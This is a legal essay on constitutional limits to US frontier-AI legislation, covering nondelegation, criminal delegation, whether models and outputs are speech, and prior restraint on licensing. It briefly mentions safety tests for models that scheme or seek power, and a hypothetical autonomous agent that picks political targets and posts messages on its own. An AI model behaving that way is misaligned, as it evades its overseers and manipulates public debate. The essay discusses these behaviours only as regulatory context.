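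The bill's outright ban on superintelligence has a different weakness, which is that its definition may be too vague. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A nondelegation challenge would be weak because Congress itself would have chosen those words. But they may already cover existing models. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, the day Sanders announced the plan, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could quote that statement to argue that the ban covers Astra. Whether the definition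 gives developers fair warning is a vagueness question under due process.

The sponsors also want to pause advanced development until the new regulator is running and has set its rules. Congress may make a law depend on a future event, as the Supreme Court accepted in an 1813 case about trade restrictions with Britain and France. But here the agency controls the event, and the pause would never end if it never finished its rules. A deadline would make the provision much easier to defend.

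### Prison and the *Touby* case

Congress can let an agency decide what counts as a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple had been convicted of making a designer drug called Euphoria, which the Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily banned under a power to act when there was an "imminent hazard to the public safety". They argued that only Congress could ban the drug, and that a delegation enforced with prison sentences should need more than an intelligible principle.

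The Court unanimously upheld the convictions. It did not decide whether criminal penalties call for stricter guidance, because the drug statute would have met a stricter test. Before banning a drug, the attorney general had to consider its history of abuse, the scale of that abuse and the risk to public health. The attorney general also had to publish a notice 30 days ahead and consider any comments from the health secretary. The ban could last only a year, with a possible six-month extension.

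As Wilkins describes it, the power to define "advanced" AI has none of those limits. The Secretary would not have to find a danger, and a definition could last until the Secretary changed it. If the bill's full text requires findings, the clause is closer to *Touby* and the constitutional risk is lower. If it does not, the clause begins to resemble the oil statute in *Panama Refining*, which also let an official decide whether conduct was a crime without saying what should guide the decision. The government could cite the bill's general purpose of preventing an AI catastrophe as guidance. A court might accept that for a permit requirement, but I expect at least some judges who accept broad civil delegations to hesitate over a 20-year sentence.

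### A redraft of the "advanced AI" clause

The sponsors could keep an adjustable definition and remove most of the constitutional risk with wording along these lines:

> (a) An "advanced AI model" is a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
>
> (b) The Secretary may change this number by rule after finding, on published evidence, that the change is necessary to cover models that present a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to exclude models that do not.
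>
> (c) The number may not fall below 10^25 or rise above 10^28.
>
> (d) A change takes effect 180 days after publication. Training a model newly covered by a change is a crime only if the training began after that date and the person knew that it would exceed the new number.

Paragraph (a) sets the initial number in the statute. This also protects the rest of the law, because a court that struck down the Secretary's power to change the number could leave Congress's number in place. Paragraph (b) states the policy in terms of a harm, so a judge can ask whether the evidence supports a change. The range in paragraph (c) is arbitrary, and another might be better, but Congress has more freedom than an agency to choose an arbitrary number. Paragraph (d) gives developers time to comply and limits prison terms to people who knew they were over the threshold.

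Under this version, if someone finds a way to train a dangerous model with 10^24 operations, the Secretary cannot cover it without a new statute. Mark and Scher already worried that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and needing a statute adds further delay. A sponsor with the same worry could copy the drug law and let the Secretary, after finding an imminent hazard, cover a named model for up to a year without the usual wait. Larger changes could go to Congress under a fast-track procedure, but both chambers would have to pass them and send them to the president, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) forbids Congress to control an agency by a vote of one chamber.

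A definition based on tested abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, would match the risk more closely than one based on computing power. But the agency would then choose the tests and the passing score, so the statute would need to specify in more detail what those tests must measure.

### The case for a stricter doctrine

Supporters of a stricter doctrine think Congress should have to do more than this kind of drafting. In his *Gundy* dissent, Gorsuch argued that the framers made lawmaking difficult on purpose. A bill needs the agreement of two chambers and usually the president, which protects minorities and lets voters see who is responsible. A vague delegation avoids these safeguards. Members of Congress can claim credit for making AI safe and blame the Secretary for the restrictions.

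Gorsuch would let Congress leave officials three kinds of work: filling in details, finding facts that trigger a rule Congress has written, and performing duties that already belong to another branch. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds would probably pass as details, and a finding that a model can help build a biological weapon is a finding of fact. The standard for weighing benefits against risks is harder to fit into these categories, since deciding how many lives a benefit is worth is a policy judgment. The power to set "bounds" on capability growth would be at serious risk of failing his test unless Congress said what the bounds were for.

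Scholars disagree about whether the founding generation believed the Constitution limited delegation. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley, in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), found that early Congresses delegated broad powers with little constitutional objection. Ilan Wurman's *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) replied that the early debates do show a limit, though members disagreed about where it lay. The history seems too mixed to settle the matter. A practical objection to Gorsuch's view, that detailed statutes go out of date, is stronger for AI than for most subjects. If Congress had written detailed model standards in 2023, it would have written them for GPT-4. Gorsuch's supporters can reply that this is a reason to pass new laws more often, but Congress has not passed any law on frontier models.

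On the present Court, Thomas, Gorsuch and Alito would probably vote for a stricter rule, but they would need two more votes. Roberts joined Gorsuch's opinion in 2019 but Kagan's in 2025. Kavanaugh was once interested in Gorsuch's approach but has since expressly defended the existing test. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion without writing her own. None of these three seems ready to strike down a licensing statute merely because its safety standard is broad, and Kavanaugh might treat a law about AI weapons as a security measure.

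Criminal penalties are the most likely way to change that count. Thomas argued in his *Learning Resources* dissent that the nondelegation rule protects life, liberty and property and does not apply to tariffs, so he would be lenient about some trade powers but not about a prison term. Because *Touby* left open whether criminal delegations need more guidance, Roberts or Barrett could vote against an open-ended "advanced AI" crime without abandoning *Consumers' Research*. The three liberal justices could do the same, since Kagan's test requires a boundary that a court can find.

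## Whether AI models are protected speech

A licensing statute that grants power clearly and sets firm limits on the agency can still fail if the First Amendment covers what it licenses. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a frontier model is speech, and there may be no single answer. A license could apply to training a model, publishing research and code, releasing the weights, selling access to a copy on the developer's servers, or the model's output, which includes text, software and sometimes actions. Some of these are much closer to expression than others.

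Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. If the First Amendment does not cover an activity, as it does not cover burglary, a law against that activity normally needs only a rational basis. If it does cover the activity, the government has to justify the restriction but may still win. The First Amendment covers advertising, for example, but does not protect a false advertisement.

### Three cases about source code

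The first important ruling on computer code concerned a license requirement. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. Export rules restricted encryption, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and the rules lacked the safeguards that a license for speech needs.

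The panel opinion in Bernstein's case has no legal force today. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but the government then let Bernstein post his code, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite the case for the slogan "code is speech", which goes well beyond what the panel decided. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads it as establishing only that being code does not prevent something from being speech.

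Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further than the *Bernstein* panel and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not decide whether the license requirement was valid, and sent the case back to the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

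Eric Corley, who ran a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code, the form that computers run, can be speech when programmers use them to communicate with each other. It still upheld an order against Corley because the law applied to the program for what it could make a computer do, not for any idea it conveyed.

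An AI law that applied to a model because it can break into power grids would, like the law in *Corley*, regulate code because of what it can do. But the program in *Corley* had a single function, which the law prohibited, while a frontier model can do thousands of things, nearly all of them lawful. Blocking the model's release would therefore restrict much more speech.

### The 2026 ruling on functional code

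Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who lack a manufacturer's license. The company argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected that argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, holding that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. Judges deciding whether code is protected must consider its technical form, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything.

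The court also rejected the comparison with a musical score. It reasoned that playing or composing music is always expressive, and that a score cannot carry out a task merely because someone has written it.

The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add this information. The court therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection. That is true in the Third Circuit, which had not previously decided the question, but a company that could sue in the Sixth Circuit would much prefer to rely on *Junger*.

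Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) say in their petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling created an acknowledged split among the appeals courts. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first chose not to respond, the Court asked for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. The request suggests some interest in the case, although the Court turns down most petitions even after asking for a response. Until it rules, the law will vary by region. Most of the largest American AI laboratories are in California, where the withdrawal of *Bernstein* left no binding appellate ruling on whether code is speech.

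### Research and training

A paper on how to train a model is plainly speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably also protects training and inference algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them. They suggest that commercial research may receive less protection than academic work. Their view of algorithms is convincing for published code. But when a company runs code on its own servers, only a machine receives it, and the *Corley* court considered communication with a computer outside the First Amendment.

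The government can forbid a chemist from making a nerve agent much more easily than it can forbid her from writing about one. The SAFE AI draft's possible ban on fully automated AI research would similarly restrict experiments, so a laboratory could still publish whatever its human researchers discovered.

A training run is a computation in a data center that conveys no message to anyone. A developer could reply that training is how it produces speech, and that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating the means of producing speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink, partly because an exemption left only a few large newspapers paying it. A licensing law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would likewise apply to only a few large companies.

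But Congress may treat one medium differently because of its special characteristics. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule requiring cable operators to carry local television stations, because those operators control which channels reach the home. Large training runs may produce models with dangerous abilities, a risk that large purchases of newsprint don't create. A license for training would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny at most, and only if a court accepted that the finished model's answers are speech.

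A developer's choice of training data may be more expressive than the computation. California now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win, and left the law in force. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The case concerns compelled disclosure, so even a victory for xAI might not settle whether training is speech.

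### Model weights

Rozenshtein agrees with Mark and Scher that the First Amendment does not generally protect model weights, mainly because weights instruct a machine and even experts cannot read them. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and read *Bernstein* as holding that object code is not expressive. But the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code, as the Third Circuit pointed out, and *Corley* treated object code as speech between programmers. Precedent therefore supports Mark and Scher's conclusion less than they suggest.

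The fact that people cannot read weights also does not settle whether weights are speech. People cannot read the numbers in a music file either, but banning the file would ban the song. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this point, since he thinks the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because players never read its code. Whether a file is speech must therefore depend partly on what it produces when someone runs it. A music file produces one work that a musician chose, while weights produce answers that depend on the user's question and that nobody chose in advance. Whether weights are speech thus depends heavily on whether those answers are speech.

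This creates a tension in Mark and Scher's position, because they think the First Amendment probably does protect text that people use a model to write. If people have a right to speak with a tool, the government cannot be entirely free to ban it. Rozenshtein's practical answer is that hundreds of millions of people use hosted models and have no need for the weights. That works for most users, but it is less satisfying for a journalist who wants to run a model on her own computer because she cannot send a source's documents to an AI company.

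Developers can also argue that weights communicate scientific information, since researchers examine published models to learn how they work. Rozenshtein answers with law professor Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*, that everything conveys information about itself. A padlock shows how that padlock works, for example, and robbing a bank shows how to rob one. Kerr's point defeats any claim that all weights are speech. It is less persuasive against a researcher who publishes a small model as evidence for a paper's findings, but the computing thresholds in the 2026 bills would exempt that researcher.

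Rozenshtein allows one more exception, for someone who releases weights to protest something, such as AI regulation. The First Amendment would cover the protest, but the government could still prevail under intermediate scrutiny. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, because the government needed the cards for reasons unrelated to his message.

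His conclusion that there is no general right to distribute weights seems correct for frontier models. It also helps regulators, because released weights are the hardest thing to control. A company can monitor or switch off a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

### Who could claim the answers as speech

A model has no constitutional rights, so someone else, such as its developer, must claim its answers as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas social media laws, the Supreme Court majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own content standards. AI developers also write rules about what their models should refuse to say and what tone they should take, and train the models to follow them.

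The majority in *Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that simply give users what they appear to want. JOLT Digest reports that lower courts have since cited that reservation in cases against Meta and TikTok. In a concurrence quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a platform that told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. She asked whether a human being had still made an expressive choice if a large language model decided what counted as hateful.

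*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that developers have made no such expressive choice. They design a chatbot to say almost anything, including things they have never thought of and would not endorse, so in Salib's view its answers are no more their speech than a child's words are her parents' speech. But *Moody* protects platforms that have not endorsed every post they carry. The sensible dividing line is between the developer's general rules and a particular answer. A company makes an expressive choice when it trains its model to discuss both sides of the abortion debate, but not when the model answers a user's question about gutters.

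Users have a broader claim. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (The Volokh Conspiracy), the law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to think that the First Amendment covers AI output, mainly because of users' rights. A user may be a speaker who uses the model as a tool, for example to draft a letter to a newspaper. The EFF, a digital-rights group, makes the same point about instructions to a chatbot. But the user is more often a listener who asks a question and reads the answer.

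*The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) for the listener's claim. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made Americans send the Post Office a written request before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. Justice William Brennan wrote separately that the recipients had rights of their own, even though the senders were foreign governments whose rights were doubtful.

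Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) object in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech and nobody can have a First Amendment right to receive it. *Lamont* does not answer this objection, because human beings wrote the propaganda in that case. Mark and Scher add that hearing a tree fall does not turn the noise into speech. But a chatbot's answer, unlike the sound of a falling tree, can inform the reader about a subject such as tax law. She can understand, doubt and repeat it as she could if a person had written it. Judges would probably hesitate to hold that the government may restrict most of what people read on their screens without any First Amendment review.

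TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that without First Amendment protection for AI models, the government could dictate what they must say as well as what they cannot. This somewhat overstates the danger. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions. As the Third Circuit reads that case, the Court assumed the data was a mere commodity but objected to the law because it discriminated by viewpoint. A law that made every chatbot praise the president could fail for the same reason, even if a court treated the chatbot as a product.

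### The *Garcia* ruling and hosted models

The best-known decision on chatbot output left the question open. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother sued the company, which argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the company compared the chatbot to characters in video games and people on social media.

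In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She let claims about the product's design proceed. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The decision does not bind other judges, and it left open whether chatbot output is speech.

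The same defense is now before another federal court. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even a ruling that the First Amendment covers ChatGPT's output would not necessarily end such a case. Volokh (2024) notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output remains subject to the usual exceptions, such as defamation.

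If a model's answers are speech for the people who read them, a license for a hosted model needs more justification than a license for weights. When the government blocks a hosted model, it blocks every future answer, including the harmless ones. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models had this effect. An American who used Fable 5 to research an article would have had a much stronger speech claim than someone who wanted to download the weights.

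Some AI outputs never reach a reader, such as the commands an agent sends to a bank's computers while its user is asleep. Under *Corley*, those commands are probably not speech, because they take effect without anyone reading them and deciding to act. An agent that writes and posts political messages on its own is harder to classify, because people do read them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an agent only to bring down politicians who favor AI regulation and lets it choose the targets and the words. Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects output with so little human contribution.

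### Rules about capability and rules about content

If the First Amendment covers the licensed activity, the level of scrutiny depends on what the rule targets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) considers it essential to ask whether an AI rule is content-neutral, singles out a subject, or favors a viewpoint. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules and strict scrutiny to rules that single out a subject, and they almost never uphold rules that favor a viewpoint.

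A requirement to license every model trained with more than 10^26 operations is content-neutral, since the threshold is the same for a model that writes poetry and one that writes malware. A test of whether a model can break into a protected computer network is also content-neutral. Both would probably face intermediate scrutiny if the government's purpose was unrelated to suppressing speech.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests that such a rule could survive. Congress had in effect banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and unanimously upheld the law. The justices who joined the main opinion applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a goal that didn't depend on which videos they watched. The government also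 worried that China might manipulate what users saw, which is much more closely tied to content, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law for the data concern alone. The Court also deferred to Congress's predictions about national security.

A court could use the same approach for AI and avoid deciding whether models are speech. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and control by a foreign adversary was central to it, so an American laboratory could fairly argue that its case is different.

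The government would also need evidence that less restrictive measures would not work. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Massachusetts law that kept protesters away from abortion clinics, and struck it down because the state had not seriously tried such measures. An AI agency that refused to allow a model's release would therefore need to explain why better filters or a limited launch would not have been enough.

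The level of scrutiny is hardest to choose when the dangerous capability is giving people information. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of a frontier model that users could easily induce to give detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. A Lawfare analysis called the First Amendment case against the bill "quite weak". The analysis is persuasive about the bill's purpose, which was to prevent deaths rather than suppress an idea. But an official would have to read the model's answers to know whether the ban applied, and the harm would occur only after a person had understood and used them. *Corley* is less helpful here because the program in that case instructed a computer rather than a person.

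A court might instead follow *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A group wanted to teach a Kurdish organization, which the government had designated as terrorist, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. Federal law made such training a crime. The Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny because whether the law applied to the group depended on what it wanted to say. The Court still upheld the law, six to three, largely because of the government's interest in fighting terrorism. The government's interest in banning models that teach people to make biological weapons would be at least as strong, but the government would have to show that the instructions added something to what a determined person could already find.

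Drafters can reduce this risk by basing the rule on what a model helps people do instead of which topics it discusses. The agency could test whether novices who use the model complete more steps of a difficult laboratory procedure than novices who do not. A model that discussed pathogens at length but gave no practical help would pass. The test would still depend partly on the information the model provides, so it would not guarantee intermediate scrutiny, but it would make clear that the government is concerned with what people can do with the model.

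A license condition about the opinions a model expresses would require a different analysis. Suppose the new regulator refused to approve a model until it gave more balanced answers about elections. In *Moody*, Texas defended its law as a way to correct the platforms' political bias, and the Court held that the government may not restrict private speech to achieve a better balance of views. A developer could rely on that holding, at least if it had trained the model under its own standards. A condition that banned all answers about elections would not favor any view, but it would probably still face strict scrutiny because it singled out a subject.

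Vague safety standards could let a regulator condition licenses on the views a model expresses, without any vote in Congress. If a statute let the regulator block "harmful" models, one administration could treat political misinformation as a harm and the next could treat progressive bias as one. The SAFE draft's reference to "unacceptable danger" would leave less room for this if the bill listed the dangers and barred the Secretary from considering a model's opinions.

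## License requirements as prior restraints

If a court holds that people have a First Amendment right to read a model's answers, Congress could still make a developer pay for harm its model caused, within the usual limits on punishing speech. Requiring approval before release would be much harder to defend, because courts presume that a prior restraint is invalid. But they have upheld some license requirements that affect speech, including permits for rallies. An approval requirement for AI models might survive too, depending on what officials examine and how quickly they must decide.

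### Why courts presume prior restraints invalid

Until 1695, English printers needed a license for nearly everything they published. American lawyers inherited the view that freedom of the press means, at a minimum, freedom from that kind of control, and the Supreme Court relied on it in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's Minneapolis newspaper was viciously antisemitic and accused the police chief and other officials of protecting gangsters. A state judge found the paper "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" and permanently barred Near from publishing another like it. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, ruling that the state could not stop his future issues, though officials could still sue him for libel.

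To punish speech after publication, the government must bring a case and prove it, and by then the public has seen the speech. A licensing official can block the same speech by not acting on an application, and the public may never learn what it contained.

This reasoning assumes that later punishment is sufficient, which is doubtful for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. But the Court in *Near* allowed for extreme cases, accepting that the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

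The government tried to use that exception in 1971, when *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled for the newspapers six to three in *New York Times v. United States*. Its unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat this as the Court's own test, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. White also stressed that Congress had not authorized such an injunction. A licensing statute would remove that weakness in the government's case, but no majority has decided how much difference it would make.

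### The hydrogen-bomb article

A federal judge found Stewart's test satisfied in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing an informed debate about nuclear weapons. When the magazine sent his material to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, officials replied that it contained secrets and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

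The Atomic Energy Act applied even though Morland had never had access to classified documents. It treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, a rule known as "born secret", and lets the government ask a court to stop disclosure. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, while one against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

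While the magazine appealed, other people showed how little the injunction was protecting. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on bomb design in a public library at the government's Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a California programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. *The Press Connection*, another Madison publication, printed the letter on September 16. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

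No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so other judges do not have to follow it. An AI regulator could still cite the case as an example of a judge restraining technical information before it caused any harm. But nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs worked, and Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes is also hard to limit, because a bad enough disaster would outweigh one magazine article however small its probability.

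### Film censors and park permits

A licensing statute restrains every applicant before any judge is involved, unlike Warren's order, which restrained one article after a hearing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set the rules for licensing the content of speech. Maryland required cinemas to submit each film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and a court convicted him, although the state conceded that the board would have approved the film.

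The Supreme Court reversed the conviction but did not forbid film licensing. It held that a censor must, within a short, fixed period, either grant a license or go to court and prove there that the First Amendment does not protect the film. The court must then reach a final decision promptly. Three years later, in *Teitel Film v. Cusack*, the justices rejected a Chicago procedure that could take up to 57 days before the city went to court.

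These rules apply only when officials consider the content of the speech. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned permits for park events of more than 50 people. Organizers of rallies to legalize marijuana, who had sometimes been denied permits, argued that the city had to follow *Freedman*. The Court unanimously disagreed, because park officials could refuse a permit only for reasons unrelated to the message, such as a double booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event.

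Under *Thomas*, even a content-neutral scheme must have standards definite enough for a judge to tell whether a refusal was lawful. Mark and Scher therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that such a scheme needs no procedural safeguards, since they count clear standards among those safeguards. Chicago's officials also had at most 28 days to decide, so the Court did not have to consider an open-ended delay. A city needs permits partly because two rallies cannot use the same lawn at once, but any number of developers can release AI models on the same day, so the government would need a different justification for licensing them.

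Courts require definite standards most strictly when an official could use a permit to punish critics. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), a suburb of Cleveland required newspapers to get the mayor's permission to put newsracks on the sidewalk. The mayor could refuse, or impose any conditions "deemed necessary and reasonable by the Mayor". The Supreme Court struck down those provisions 4–3. An editor who needs the mayor's permission may soften the paper's coverage of the mayor, and no court would see evidence of it. The newspaper could therefore bring a facial challenge without first applying for a permit.

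This exception would let a developer sue over an AI licensing statute on the day it became law. But *Lakewood* applies only if the license has a close connection to expression, and the Court gave building permits as an example of a license that does not. A permit to train a model in a data center looks rather like a building permit, while approval to release a chatbot that discusses politics with millions of people is closer to the newsrack permits in *Lakewood*.

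### Licensing a trade or profession

The government could avoid much of this doctrine by persuading a court that it was licensing a business, as states license doctors and lawyers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Securities and Exchange Commission had barred Christopher Lowe from working as an investment adviser after several criminal convictions, and it wanted to stop his investment newsletters too. The Supreme Court read the statute to exempt genuine newsletters, so it did not decide how far the business-licensing argument goes under the Constitution. Justice White, in a concurrence that two other justices joined, argued that the government may license a person who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client, but that a license requirement regulates speech when there is no such personal relationship.

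A developer has no such relationship with the millions of strangers its chatbot may advise about an illness or a divorce. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which Mark and Scher cite, gives the government a stronger argument for licensing software. The company in that case sold a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. A federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the company to register as a trading adviser, because it told customers to follow every signal mechanically. This reasoning applies even more strongly to an AI agent that trades by itself, but not to a chatbot that explains how futures work.

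Since then, the Court has made it harder to defend restrictions on speech as regulation of a profession. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled five to four against a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The majority refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but it kept two narrower exceptions: rules that require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own services, and rules that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally.

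*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) limited the exception for conduct. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She only talked to clients and used no drugs or physical methods, according to *The First Amendment in Therapy*. Two lower courts upheld the ban as a regulation of professional conduct, but the Supreme Court reversed on March 31, eight to one. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that the law, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech by content and viewpoint. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Colorado had described the therapy as "conduct", "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality" (quoted in Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Most Applications of Conversion Therapy Ban* (2026)). Justice Ketanji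 Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that Chiles was "not speaking in the ether" but treating minors as a licensed professional (Stohr (2026), in *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*).

The ruling weakens an argument that Mark and Scher made six months earlier. They argued that safety tests target a model's conduct, such as scheming or seeking power, and that stopping a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon is closer to banning conduct than to banning speech. After *Chiles*, the government can hardly classify a model's answer as conduct when the model only answers a question. Mark and Scher concede elsewhere that the weapon instructions would still be speech. Their argument remains sound for an agent that breaks into a server.

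*Chiles* may not reach much further than that. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that it will weaken defenses of other medical regulations, but its *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* notes that Gorsuch claimed to limit the decision to treatments consisting only of speech. Colorado's law also took a side on a contested question, while a test of hacking ability does not. The plaintiff did not challenge the licensing requirement for counselors. Congress could probably require developers to show that they have adequate security and qualified staff, as long as officials did not use the license to control models' output.

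Professional licensing fits the private auditors (IVOs) much better. An auditor examines one client's model and exercises judgment about it, which is the relationship White described.

Congress could require disclosure instead of approval. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish information about a new frontier model before or when they deploy it, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A developer that publishes the information can release the model without waiting for an official's approval, so the duty is not a prior restraint. A court would review the duty as compelled speech, and the *NIFLA* exception for factual disclosures might cover much of it.

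### Testing the MONITOR Act's approval step

Early reports on the MONITOR Act's approval requirement give more detail about who would decide on approvals than about the procedure they would follow. If the First Amendment applies, that procedure could determine whether courts uphold the requirement.

The regulator would probably use both content-neutral and content-based tests. *Thomas* would apply to a test of hacking ability, but a court might apply *Freedman* if officials have to judge the model's answers about pathogens. Mark and Scher expect any approval system to include some content-based rules. Since a refusal could rest on either kind of test, the safest course is to make the whole procedure meet *Freedman*.

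Under *Freedman*, a license requirement would be invalid without a deadline for the decision, and the deadline would have to cover the auditors' work as well as the regulator's. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Supreme Court considered Dallas's license requirement for sexually oriented businesses. The police chief had 30 days to decide, but the business first had to pass fire, health and building inspections, which had no time limit. Six justices agreed that the city could not enforce the requirement against businesses engaged in protected expression. The MONITOR Act would have the same defect if it gave the regulator 30 days but started that period only when an IVO finished its assessment.

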